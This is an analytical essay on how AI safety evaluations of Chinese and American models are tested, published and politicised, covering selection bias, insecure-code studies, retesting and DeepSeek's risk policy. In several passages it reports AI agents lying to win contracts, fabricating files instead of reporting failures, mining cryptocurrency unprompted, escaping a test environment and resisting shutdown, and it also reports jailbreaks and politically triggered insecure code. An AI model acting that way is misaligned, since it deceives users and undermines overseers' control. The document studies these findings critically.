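The strongest argument for publishing is that nobody has a complete list of the people who need to know. A developer of conventional software can often push an update to its users. But people share retrained and renamed copies of open-weight models, and a public report is the only notice that can reach the users of those copies. Publication also lets other evaluators correct mistakes, which matters when their estimates of the same model differ by months.

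Defenders need both the models and information about them. Axios reports that the security company Graphistry said GLM-5.2 was the first open-weight model it had tested that it would recommend for "frontier-like" cybersecurity work. A company that can't get help from an American model would want to know that. Fasano and colleagues also accept that GLM-5.3's abilities can help people secure their systems.

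But telling defenders that a model is good also tells criminals. Withholding the test method doesn't prevent this, because an attacker can use the finding that a model is "the best open model for hacking, and it refuses nothing" without knowing how the evaluator tested it. Public warnings also spread the model's name. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned publicly about open-weight models with strong hacking skills on 17 August, days after Zhipu presented GLM-5.3. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the model's arrival lent credibility to both sides of the debate about releasing such weights.

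Publishing the flaws of a famous model seems to give it little extra publicity. Zhipu itself announced that GLM-5.3 had scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, and Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that this score beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Criminals could therefore learn that the model was good at hacking without hearing it from Irregular. The absence of refusals was newer information, though anyone with a copy of the model could have discovered it in a few minutes.

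The risk is much greater for an obscure model. If a small developer has released a capable model with no safeguards and only a few hundred people have downloaded it, a report might attract more attackers than the model has users. The evaluator should first write to the developer, any hosts and the site that distributes the weights, and ask the site to add a warning or take the model down. Removal can't recall existing copies. It may still prevent most future copies when only a few hundred exist, though it would have been pointless for GLM-5.3 by September.

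All this suggests a modest addition to the British group's schedule for its harmful answers. On 11 January 2027, when it sends Zhipu the figure of 40 in 500, it also sends the prompt, because only Zhipu can keep the next model from having the same weakness. It sends the prompt in confidence to the large hosts and AISI the same day. Two weeks later it publishes both compliance rates, a fingerprint of the prompt and a date in July when it will reconsider whether to release the text. It shouldn't mention the prompt's length or the kind of trick it uses, since either detail would shorten an attacker's search without helping users.

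## Keeping political and commercial interests from choosing the findings

When the British group publishes its figure of 40 in 500, readers will compare it with other safety results they have seen. Which ones they have seen depends on which models and tests evaluators chose, which results they or their superiors released, and which of those journalists and politicians repeated. If these people consistently favour one country or company, the public can get a false picture even though every published number is correct.

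### How equal flaw rates come to look unequal

Suppose an institute in country A tests 20 domestic models and 20 from country B. Five models from each country have a serious flaw. The institute doesn't want to embarrass domestic companies, so it publishes most of the good results for their models and most of the bad results for foreign ones.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 20 | 20 |
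| Models with a serious flaw | 5 | 5 |
| Flawed models whose results the institute releases | 1 | 4 |
| Clean models whose results the institute releases | 9 | 3 |
| Flaw rate among released results | 10% | 57% |

If the institute releases a share *f* of its bad results and a share *c* of its clean ones, then

odds of a flaw among released results = true odds × *f* / *c*.

The true odds are 1 to 3 in both countries. The ratio *f* / *c* is 4 for country B and one-third for country A, so the choice of what to release makes the odds look twelve times higher in B. Other evaluators who repeated the 17 published tests would confirm all of them without detecting this distortion.

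If the institute had listed all 40 models it tested, even without the missing results, readers could have worked out that the flaw rate was between 5% and 55% in country A and between 20% and 85% in country B. Those ranges overlap, so readers would have known not to conclude that B's models were worse.

### Which models are tested

The American government's testing centre, CAISI, published five reports on Chinese open-weight models between January 2025 and August 2026, according to Just Security. CAISI also tests American models under agreements with their developers (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026), but the public learns much less about those results. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that the safety documents for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British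 institute, AISI, but none found by CAISI.

Confidentiality terms or a staff shortage could explain this as well as favouritism could. Transformer reports that AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. But the US government has published such results before, when CAISI's predecessor and AISI released joint evaluations of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024.

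Daniel Remler, the former State Department official who wrote the Just Security article, makes the opposite complaint about Britain. He says that AISI's publications covered only American systems until 2026, and that much of the international AI policy community has given China "a free pass."

The first claim is roughly right, with some qualifications. In July 2026 UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gave results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The paper, which AISI called its first public analysis of how far open-weight models trail closed ones, came out before Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3. AISI had also tested open-weight models internally for most of 2025, so part of what Remler noticed was a failure to publish. When AISI released its first results in May 2024, it concealed the names of the five models, so outsiders can't confirm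 that all were American.

A government can also decide which models its allies test. In September 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before AISI did, "because they're American companies". *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI for the second time in a month. The administration reversed its request in October, according to a Telegraph story relayed by *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). If the request had stood, AISI could have continued testing any Chinese model with downloadable weights, but could not have tested the newest American models before their release. Its published record would then have focused disproportionately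 on Chinese models without anyone at AISI intending it.

Leaving a country's models out of studies can also make them look safer than they are. The Chinese business site Huxiu (2026) published a translation of a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. According to the report, the most rigorous studies of whether AI could help someone build a biological weapon have left out Chinese models. One such study, from February 2026, tested only models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. A search for published evidence of biological risk would therefore turn up American models, regardless of what Chinese models can do.

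### Which tests are run

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told CAISI to study Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship", and to publish the results "as appropriate". In the same plan, the administration addressed political bias in American models through federal purchasing rules, and didn't ask CAISI to publish scores for those models.

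CAISI carried out the order fairly carefully. In its November 2025 evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, it asked the same questions in Chinese, English, Spanish and Arabic, and tested OpenAI's GPT-5 alongside four Chinese models. Kimi agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI also reported that the model was "relatively uncensored" outside Chinese, a finding it would have left out if its aim had been propaganda.

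A study in *PNAS Nexus* supports the general finding. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community, reports that the study put 145 political questions to models from China and elsewhere. The Chinese models refused more questions and gave more inaccurate answers. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was smaller than the one between Chinese and non-Chinese models.

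Testers also have a good reason to look for party propaganda in Chinese models in particular, because China's 2023 rules on generative AI forbid services from producing content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. American developers face no equivalent rule.

But giving every model the same test isn't enough if the test can only detect agreement with one government's claims. A model that repeated Washington's positions on every subject would do very well on CAISI's questions. A fairer test would cover disputed claims by several governments, including the evaluator's own, and the evaluator would report how far each model agrees with each government's claims.

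CAISI's instructions would make it hard to add such questions. When the administration renamed the centre in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). An evaluator whose minister expects it to promote an industry has a reason not to look for embarrassing flaws in that industry's products.

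### Which results the US government released

CAISI's early results on DeepSeek's R1 went unpublished for months, which Remler blames on indecision among the Commerce Department's leaders. Companies were deciding during that time whether to adopt R1, and findings published after they had chosen were much less useful to them.

On 9 June 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out a new executive order. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the officials included the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, and the instruction to pause reflected fears that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was expected to continue testing internally. Some officials thought the executive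 order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing.

Two members of Congress objected, one from each party. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to the White House on 26 June (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He explained that the executive order sets up a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. Budd accepted the NSA's role but asked the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". His request covered all of CAISI's research, but he singled out its published findings on Chinese models, saying these findings help businesses avoid "unsafe Chinese platforms".

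CAISI was publishing again within about five weeks. It finished its assessment of Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on 8 July and released it on 17 July (CAISI, 2026). CAISI and AISI released their joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July. It isn't clear whether officials had ended the pause or only made an exception for Chinese models. The public seems to have lost little information about Chinese models because of the pause, since nine days is a short delay for a government report, but outsiders can't tell how much information they lost about American models.

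The GLM-5.2 report is evidence that CAISI does not release only bad news about China. In it, CAISI called the model's safeguards and security "mixed" and said the model might resist hijacking and jailbreaks better than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested.

Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with China, objected to a different omission in August. In a letter released by House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), he told Lutnick that CAISI had stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship, although the Action Plan explicitly called for them. The main findings on GLM-5.2 don't cover either subject, and the Kimi K3 assessment covered only hacking. If Khanna is right, the administration held back results that would have embarrassed Beijing, so officials were not simply publishing whatever hurts a rival. Disorganization is at least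 as likely an explanation, because CAISI lost one director in April after four days and another in July after three months.

A finding can change when a politician repeats it. Khanna wrote in his letter that Kimi K3 had "escaped a testing environment" and reached the open internet. He didn't mention that the testers had left a connection open, which was the main point in dispute between Frontier Security and AISI.

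### What China publishes and what it leaves out

Chinese researchers publish a good deal about the failures of Chinese models. *China's AI agents can lie and scheme*, a Reuters investigation (Baptista and Chen, 2026), drew on more than 200 documents and interviews with a dozen people. It identified at least 20 studies or evaluations since 2025 in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, copied themselves or pushed against their limits. It found no evidence that such an agent had escaped to the wider internet by itself or evaded shutdown.

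One of these studies came from researchers at Beihang University, Peking University, the University of Nottingham's Ningbo campus and the security company 360. They told each agent what its product could do and what a customer needed, then asked it to bid for a contract. Agents using Alibaba's and Moonshot's models made at least one false claim in 88% of sessions, and those using DeepSeek's did so in 84%. When the agents could learn from earlier rounds, deception rose by 12 to 20 percentage points.

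American models in the same experiment produced similar results. In another study, researchers from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology gave 11 agents tasks with broken tools and missing files. Agents from both countries guessed at answers or fabricated files instead of reporting the failure. These results look more like a general weakness of current models, but either study would have supported a headline about lying Chinese AI if it had left out the American models.

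The Reuters figures don't give a failure rate, because the 200 documents weren't 200 tests and researchers had designed many of the experiments to provoke bad behaviour. The review also concentrated on Chinese models, so it can't show which country's agents misbehave more often.

Information about real incidents is much scarcer. Newtalk (2026), a Taiwanese news site, repeats one from the Reuters story, in which an agent called ROME, linked to Alibaba, opened a connection from an Alibaba Cloud computer to an outside machine and began to mine cryptocurrency without being told to. A security system detected and blocked it. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, told Reuters that nobody knows whether China has had incidents like the OpenAI agent's attack on Hugging Face, because companies might not report them. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu didn't answer Reuters'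 questions, although the first three have said they regularly test their systems. The low disclosure rate that China Economic Review reported, 31 of 857 releases, also concerns companies, and university researchers seem to be considerably more open.

Chinese critics of a company have reasons for caution that American critics mostly don't. Article 221 of China's Criminal Law allows up to two years in prison for spreading fabrications that seriously damage a business's reputation. In January 2018, police from Inner Mongolia detained Tan Qindong, a doctor in Guangzhou who had called a popular medicinal liquor "poison" online. He spent about three months in custody before prosecutors sent the case back for lack of evidence. Nothing similar seems to have happened to an AI evaluator, and the universities in the bidding study named Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. But a researcher at a small company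 may well hesitate to accuse a national champion, particularly on a political subject. Reuters notes that Chinese AI companies haven't faced whistleblowing employees as their American rivals have.

Chinese officials have described escapes from test environments in general terms. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a deputy bureau director at the internet regulator, said the incidents companies had disclosed showed "extreme loss-of-control risks". She didn't say which country's companies she meant, though the best-known cases were American. Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, suggested that Chinese developers might need to make more progress before they encountered such cases. His remark could be an honest admission that China is behind or an excuse for not looking for them.

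Chinese media also tell readers how to interpret American findings. The translated think-tank report on Huxiu has a preface that calls it a product of confrontational thinking and warns that it "does not represent objective facts". The warning is partly fair, because the report argues for American policy. The translators still kept the finding that DeepSeek's R1 refused harmful hacking requests less than half as often as comparable American models.

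### Two studies of insecure code

Some findings are so politically useful that people repeat them before anyone has checked them. For example, American companies have reported that Chinese models write less secure software for people the Chinese government dislikes. If this is true, a contractor could introduce a vulnerability into its own systems just by identifying itself to the model.

#### CrowdStrike on DeepSeek-R1

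CrowdStrike, a large American security company, published the first well-known result in November 2025. It gave DeepSeek-R1 the same programming tasks with and without phrases about politically sensitive subjects, and ran some Western models for comparison. It ran R1 from downloaded weights, so filters on DeepSeek's service couldn't have affected the answers. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) reports that R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time without a sensitive phrase and 27.2% when the request mentioned Tibet. When CrowdStrike asked for a web application for a Uyghur community centre, R1 left out logins entirely.

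The increase is about 8 percentage points, or 43% of the original rate. Just Security says that the likelihood of severe flaws rises "by as much as half". This is accurate, but it describes the top of a range. An evaluator who tries many sensitive phrases and reports the largest effect will usually overstate it, because chance makes some effects look bigger than they are. The fair comparison uses the average over all the phrases.

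CrowdStrike thought DeepSeek probably hadn't trained the model to write bad code deliberately. Developers train Chinese models to avoid or condemn certain subjects, and that training could have unintended effects on anything the model associates with those subjects. The company using the code is at risk either way, but a side effect calls for more careful testing, while sabotage would justify a ban.

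#### Hirundo on Qwen3-Coder

Luria's own article, from October 2026, describes a study by Hirundo, a company that modifies AI models. Hirundo repeatedly asked a small version of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder to build the same web service, changing only the phrase that named the client. Users of the service could register, log in and store private text. Hirundo then ran ready-made attacks on the finished applications, which gives stronger evidence than inspecting the code for suspicious lines.

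| What Hirundo counted | Client Beijing might oppose | Client used for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Applications an attack could break into | US defence contractor: 70% (190 built) | Chinese defence contractor: 59% (190 built) |
| Applications that exposed users' private text | Hong Kong democracy group: nearly half (190 built) | Neutral client: about a third (380 built) |
| Applications an attack could break into, after an instruction to write secure code | US defence contractor: 74% (70 built) | Neutral client: 59% (140 built) |

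The first comparison is the best designed, because both clients are defence contractors and only the country differs. With 190 applications on each side, the 11-point gap has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the true gap could be anything from 1 point to 21. The Hong Kong comparison is weaker because it changes the client's politics, location and type of organization at once. One of the two neutral prompts used a football fan club, and a Hong Kong animal charity would have been a better control.

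Each of the three main results also uses a different pairing or a different measure. Four kinds of client and two measures allow 12 comparisons, and the runs with a security instruction allow two more. If no real effect existed and the 14 comparisons were independent, the chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% test for significance would be

1 − 0.95¹⁴ = 51%.

The chance that three or more would pass is about 3%. These comparisons share data, which raises that figure somewhat, but luck is still a poor explanation for all three gaps. The calculation shows why readers need to see every comparison, including those that found nothing.

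According to the anoni.net article, Hirundo had also picked this task from a sample of 11 because it showed the clearest gap. If the later applications were all new, they can confirm the effect on this task, but they can't show how Qwen3-Coder behaves on a typical one. Hirundo also didn't use the benchmark's normal scoring rule, which counts only applications that pass a full check of their functions. It explained that this rule would have excluded most of what such a small model writes. That is reasonable, but the choice could also affect the result.

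Hirundo ran its requests through only Qwen3-Coder and its own modified version of that model, with no American model as a control. An American coding model might write worse code for a Chinese defence contractor than for an American one, or vary just as much between clients for no political reason. Without that comparison, the study can show that Qwen3-Coder treats clients differently, but not that only Chinese models do.

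Luria writes of "backdoors" and compares the model to a sleeper agent, but according to the study's appendix, the study can't establish whether anyone put the gap there on purpose. Luria also says that all three gaps disappeared after Hirundo removed the model's political training. They were no longer statistically significant, but the modified model still had one significant gap between the US contractor and the neutral client. Anoni.net had found no independent replication and no reply from Alibaba's Qwen team by 1 November.

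*SecurityWeek* covered the study the day it came out. *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) reported in its summary that the code for the American contractor was 19% more likely to be hackable. A reader could easily miss that 59% of the Chinese contractor's applications were hackable too. *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West* (Uren, 2026) pointed this out and drew the more useful conclusion that anyone who uses this model's code needs other checks, whoever the client is.

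### Who gains from a finding

Hirundo sells a service that finds and fixes such problems, and its article offers readers the repaired model. Security companies find customers more easily when people are worried. Booz Allen, which reported that three of four Chinese coding models wrote more vulnerable code for the US government, earns most of its money from that government. These interests don't make the findings false, and CrowdStrike's and Hirundo's results point in the same direction. But all of these companies would have had less reason to publish if they had found nothing, so agreement among published studies is weaker evidence than it seems.

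Developers who test rivals have a more direct interest. In its report on GLM-5.3, Anthropic warned about a free product that competes with its own. OpenAI's president criticized open-weight hacking models just after GLM-5.3 launched. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic require organizations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting vulnerabilities, and that a freely downloadable alternative undermines that arrangement. CAISI and Japan's institute also found GLM-5.3 unusually capable, so the central warning doesn't depend on a competitor's word. A neutral group should still compare GLM-5.3 with Anthropic's own model, because the claim that GLM-5.3 nearly equals it rests on Anthropic's word.

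Other companies have a financial interest in reassuring the public about Chinese models. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, dismissed concerns about Kimi K3 and told Axios that excellent open-source models "should be used". Nvidia sells the chips that run them. Companies that have built products on Chinese models would find it expensive to replace them, so they have little reason to publicize flaws. Congressional investigators reviewed internal evaluation records during their inquiry into Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor. Such records may contain some of the best evidence about how Chinese models perform in ordinary work, but each company decides whether to publish them.

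### How Congress used the findings

The House Homeland Security Committee and the China committee published their joint report on that inquiry in November 2026. The press release, House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), is subtitled "China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models". In the report's foreword, however, the chairmen write that American companies use the models because they are cheap, easy to customize and competitive with leading American systems.

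The foreword relies heavily on Anthropic's test of GLM-5.3. It attributes the result to "an American frontier AI developer" without mentioning that this developer competes with Zhipu. To convey the danger, it compares GLM-5.3 to Mythos Preview, a model "deemed too dangerous for general release" five months earlier. That judgement was also Anthropic's, so the test result and the standard of danger both came from one company. The chairmen also cite a finding by CAISI's parent agency that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

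The foreword concludes that people can no longer assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in cybersecurity. CAISI's estimate of four months supports this, but Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months doesn't. The foreword itself doesn't mention that competent evaluators disagree.

The committees' fifth finding is that Chinese models can behave differently "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect." That is possible, and evaluation awareness is one reason to take it seriously. But it is an awkward basis for policy, because failing a test would count against a Chinese model while passing wouldn't count in its favour. The same doubt applies to American models, which show at least as much evaluation awareness. Anyone who makes such a claim should say what result would change their mind.

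The first group of recommendations is titled "Build the American Alternative". Congress can have good strategic reasons to do that, but a safety test can't provide them. Evaluators should expect politicians to cite their work in support of industrial policy that the evaluators never considered.

### The case for focus and secrecy

Defenders of the American approach would say much of this selection is sensible. Remler argues that American developers already publish extensive safety documentation and Chinese developers don't, so a government with little money should spend it where the public knows least. A private warning can also lead OpenAI to repair a model before release, but Moonshot can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, so publishing the flaws is often the only way to protect its model's users.

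Another argument for secrecy is that attackers can learn from detailed results which model to use and what it does well. China's intelligence services can read anything that CAISI publishes, including its methods. A classified benchmark is also less likely to leak to developers than a merely private one.

The argument for focus is strong when CAISI is choosing what to test next, but much weaker when someone uses the results to compare countries. An institute that tests ten Chinese models and no American ones may be spending its budget well, but it can't tell from those tests which country's models are safer. It also matters that American developers write their own documentation, since one of the main reasons to have outside evaluators is to fill the gaps in such accounts.

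The need for secrecy can justify withholding an attack method and sometimes an exact score, but rarely the fact that a test took place. The assessment of Kimi K3 gave scores and a plain warning about the model's safeguards without helping anyone carry out an attack. Under the June executive order, the director of the NSA, which also conducts offensive operations, decides whether to share classified results. The director could have good reasons to keep quiet about a weakness, but the public couldn't tell whether the reasons were good.

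### Remedies

#### The same tests for domestic models

The British group can give its 500 requests to an American open-weight model under the same conditions. Suppose the American model complies with 36 and Zhipu's with 40. Chance could easily produce that difference, so a headline about unsafe Chinese AI would be unfair. If the American model complied with only 5, the difference would be newsworthy. The extra run takes little extra work once the evaluator has written the requests and the scoring software.

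A hosted American model is harder to include because its service filters would be on. If the group includes one, it should compare it with Zhipu's hosted service, not with Zhipu's weights run without filters. If the group can't afford any fair comparison, it can still publish the result for Zhipu, but it should leave countries out of the title.

#### Plans registered in advance

An evaluator can write down the models, tests, comparisons and scoring rules before seeing any results, and deposit the plan somewhere that records the date. With such a plan, Hirundo's readers would know whether it had set out to measure the three main gaps. A dated plan would also have supported CAISI's statement that it chose its benchmarks for V4 Pro in advance. Evaluators could still explore, as long as they labelled unplanned findings and replicated them on new data.

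Registering the test plan in advance stops anyone from choosing a test after seeing which one gives the answer they want, though they can still choose a biased test at the start. A public plan could warn the developer of a hosted model and give it time to prepare, so the evaluator can publish only a digital fingerprint of the plan at first and release the text with the results.

#### Release of null results

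Medicine has good evidence that published research looks too favorable when researchers withhold disappointing results. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared 74 antidepressant trials registered with the American drug regulator with their published versions, where these existed. The regulator considered about half of the trials positive, but 94% of those published in journals appeared positive. Turner's group could discover this only because the regulator had a list of all the trials, including those the companies never published.

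AI evaluators have no such list. CAISI could publish one, with a row for every model it tests, giving the date and subject of each test and whether the results are public, classified or confidential under an agreement. Even a row marked "classified" would let readers calculate how wrong they might be, as in the example of the two countries. Security officials might object that a row reveals their interest in a model, but it is already well known that they examine every leading one. A university group can put all its results in one table and not issue separate press releases for the failures.

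#### Funding statements

Reuters disclosed that Singer's employer, the Carnegie Endowment, receives some American government money. When Transformer mentioned Coefficient Giving, a large grant-maker, it said in the same paragraph that Coefficient Giving is its main funder. These disclosures work because readers see them next to the claims that the funding might affect. Evaluators should also say whether they sell a remedy for the flaw they report, since this can matter more than who paid for the test.

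Disclosing the funder leaves any bias in place, and it can lead readers to reject sound work because they dislike that funder. The evaluator should therefore release enough data for a sceptic to check the result instead of guessing at motives.

#### Joint testing across countries

Remler proposes that the United States and its allies regularly conduct joint assessments like the one of Kimi K3. Ten governments already share methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which doesn't include China. He argues that joint results would make it harder for Beijing to dismiss restrictions as American protectionism.

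This would help with mistakes and make it harder for one ministry to suppress a report, but it would do less about shared interests. Beijing would notice that the two governments that tested Kimi K3 are close allies, and that Remler wants the results partly to justify restrictions on Chinese models.

A more convincing test would involve evaluators whose governments want different answers. AISI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory could agree on a set of requests, run it separately on open-weight models from both countries, and exchange results on a fixed date. Each would then have a copy of any findings the other might want to suppress. China's rules on vulnerabilities and American export controls would probably keep hacking tests out of such a project, but tests of whether agents lie should be easier to share. In the bidding experiment, Chinese researchers found that both countries' agents lie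 to win a contract, and a British team could repeat the experiment on the same models.

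## Retesting, correcting the record and tracking the developer's response

Suppose Zhipu releases a new version of its model in May 2027, four months after the British group reported 40 harmful answers to 500 requests. The group's report is still online, and a bank choosing a model may take the old figure as current. The group should either retest the model or clearly note that the result covers only the January version. It can't retest every release forever, so it should state in the report how long it will keep retesting, perhaps a year.

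### Running the same test again

The group should send the new version the same 500 requests with the same settings and compare the answers request by request. Suppose the new version complies with 25 requests, which lowers the rate from 8% to 5%. If the group treats the two runs as unrelated samples, the margin of error on that drop is about 3 percentage points, so the drop is at the edge of what chance could explain.

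The group can learn more by comparing the two versions' answers to each request than by comparing their totals. Suppose the new version refuses 22 requests that the old one answered, and answers 7 that the old one refused. An unchanged model would also answer some requests differently the second time, but it would be as likely to get worse as better. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 22 to 7 would then be under 1%, so the improvement is probably real. The group can also tell Zhipu about the seven new failures, which don't appear in the total.

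Retesting only the 40 requests the model failed to refuse would save money, but the group would report progress even if the model hadn't changed. Some of those failures were partly due to chance, so an unchanged model would refuse a few of the requests the second time.

Larger errors come from changing something other than the model. In this invented example, the group tested both the weights and Zhipu's hosted service each time:

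| | Weights without filters | Hosted service with filters |
|---|---|---|
| January version | 40 of 500 | 20 of 500 |
| May version | 38 of 500 | 5 of 500 |

Zhipu improved its filters, but the model hardly changed, and a bank that downloads the weights gets no benefit from the filters. A group that had tested only the weights in January and only the service in May would wrongly announce that Zhipu had removed almost nine-tenths of the problem.

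Changing the instructions can distort a retest just as badly. One explicit instruction nearly eliminated the shutdown resistance that Fangcun had measured, so a retester who tidied up the prompt could report a repair that never happened. For agents, the harness also affects the results. Quasa's *DeepSeek V4 Pro Safety Depends on the Agent Harness* (2026) describes AgentS4D, a study that ran 328 risky cases on every combination of five models and four harnesses, 6,560 runs in all. Quasa, a freelancing platform, concludes that users should assess a model and its harness together. Retesters therefore need to keep a copy of the old harness, even if a better one has come out.

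The evaluator's own tools also change. If a newer AI model judges the answers, the same answers can get a different score. The simplest protection is to run the old weights again alongside the new ones, as Concordia AI did when it compared the August version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro with its predecessor in a single study. Concordia AI also searched its logs of ability tests for refusals, because a model that has learned to refuse can look like one that has lost a dangerous skill. If the developer has withdrawn a hosted version, the evaluator can't run it again but can at least have the new judge score that version's saved answers.

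Zhipu may also have trained the new version on the requests that the group sent it. If so, the model could refuse those and still answer similar ones, so the group should withhold some of the requests that the model failed on.

### Corrections, replies and notices of repair

The group should issue a correction if it made a mistake and an update if the model has changed. Readers who can't tell the two apart may think that a repaired model was never faulty, or that a faulty test was sound when the group ran it.

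Suppose Zhipu shows that 6 of the 40 answers the group counted as harmful were harmless. The group should put the corrected figure of 34 at the top of the report, with the date and the old figure, and send it to every host and government office that received the original. But Zhipu has no reason to point out harmful answers that the group mistook for refusals. If 2% of the 460 supposed refusals were harmful, that adds about nine, and the true figure is about 43. If the group corrects only the errors the developer reports, its corrections will therefore tend to favour the developer. Before it publishes a new number, the group should have someone recheck a sample of both the answers counted as harmful and the supposed refusals.

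The group should publish the developer's reply next to the finding it concerns, in the developer's own words, no matter when it arrives. The group can set a length limit and answer factual claims below the reply. It shouldn't soften the finding in return for a friendlier reply.

In a notice of repair, the group should state who confirmed the repair and where it applies. "Zhipu reports a fix" is much weaker than "we repeated the attack on the new version and it failed". One or two attempts may be enough to check a repair of the takeover vulnerability, but the harmful answers need the full retest. Old downloads keep the flaw, so the group should mark it as repaired in a particular version, not simply as closed. The notice should go to everyone who received the warning, since a company that stopped using the model in March won't otherwise know that it can use it again.

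### An early test that companies hadn't asked for

The best evidence that publication can change a developer's conduct comes from tests of an older kind of AI, commercial software that classified people in photographs as men or women. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru reported that products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii made far more mistakes on women with darker skin than on men with lighter skin. That August, Deborah Raji and Buolamwini ran the same photographs through the companies' new versions and through products from Amazon and Kairos, which the original study had left out.

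| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, original test | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

IBM and Microsoft had replied to the original study. Megvii apparently made no public reply, but its error rate fell by more percentage points than any other developer's, so a developer that doesn't reply may still have read the findings. IBM's case shows why retesting is worthwhile. The company had announced an error rate of about 3.5% from its own test of the new version on similar photographs, but the outside researchers then measured a rate roughly five times as high. Amazon disputed its result, arguing in part that the researchers hadn't used the latest version of its software.

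The companies that the first study named did much better than the two it didn't name, Amazon and Kairos, as one would expect if publicity worked. But nobody had measured those two earlier, so they may have started from a worse position. The flaw was also unusually easy to repair, because a company could add photographs to its training data and then replace the model for every customer at once. A developer of open weights can't replace every user's copy.

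Language model developers have a more mixed record. DeepSeek quickly closed the open database that Wiz had found in January 2025. Within days, researchers also reported a 100% success rate for jailbreaks against DeepSeek's R1 (Dyos, 2025, *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts*). DeepSeek doesn't seem to have responded publicly to that report. Later that year, it disputed the jailbreak that CERT/CC had reported. American developers can be just as unresponsive, as xAI was to Barton-Cooper's report.

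### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of how it manages "systemic risks". The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026) reports that loss of control includes deception and resistance to changes in a model's goals. This presumably covers a model that rewrites its shutdown script.

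DeepSeek will place each new model in one of three tiers, separately for each area:

| Tier | The model's abilities in that area | Conditions for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Passing the applicable safety assessments |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading models available only through controlled services | An analysis of how close the model is to unacceptable harm, strict safeguards, a test without guardrails, and the ethics committee's approval |
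| L3 | At or above those leading models | A documented safety margin and the committee's approval |

Approval for DeepSeek's online service doesn't cover the weights. Every model that DeepSeek plans to release as open weights must be tested without the service's guardrails, according to 刘 (2026), *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability, as 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) reports. The committee that approves releases has at least seven members. They come from departments including management, product, operations and security, and DeepSeek may also invite outside experts, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. So some of the people who approve a release will also have a stake in shipping it, though ChinaTechNews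 reports that DeepSeek keeps its evaluation teams separate from its release teams.

The tiers depend on what other companies have released. If a rival publishes the weights of a more dangerous model, DeepSeek's next model can drop from L2 to L1 without becoming any safer. This has some logic, because releasing a dangerous model adds less risk if people can already download a worse one. But if every developer reasoned like this, the standard would fall with each release.

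The policy helps outside evaluators a little. According to the fullest description, *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), DeepSeek will monitor public research on its released models and accept reports of problems through its published contact channels, which gives evaluators an address and a commitment they can quote. The description mentions no deadline for a reply and no safe harbour for testers, such as a promise to leave their accounts open or protection from legal claims.

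Each DeepSeek model card will reportedly summarize the results of evaluations, including external ones. DeepSeek publishes the card with the model, and uninvited testers can start only after the release, so the external results in the card will nearly always come from evaluators DeepSeek chose. An evaluator who finds a flaw later should ask DeepSeek to add it to the card, and should publish DeepSeek's reply.

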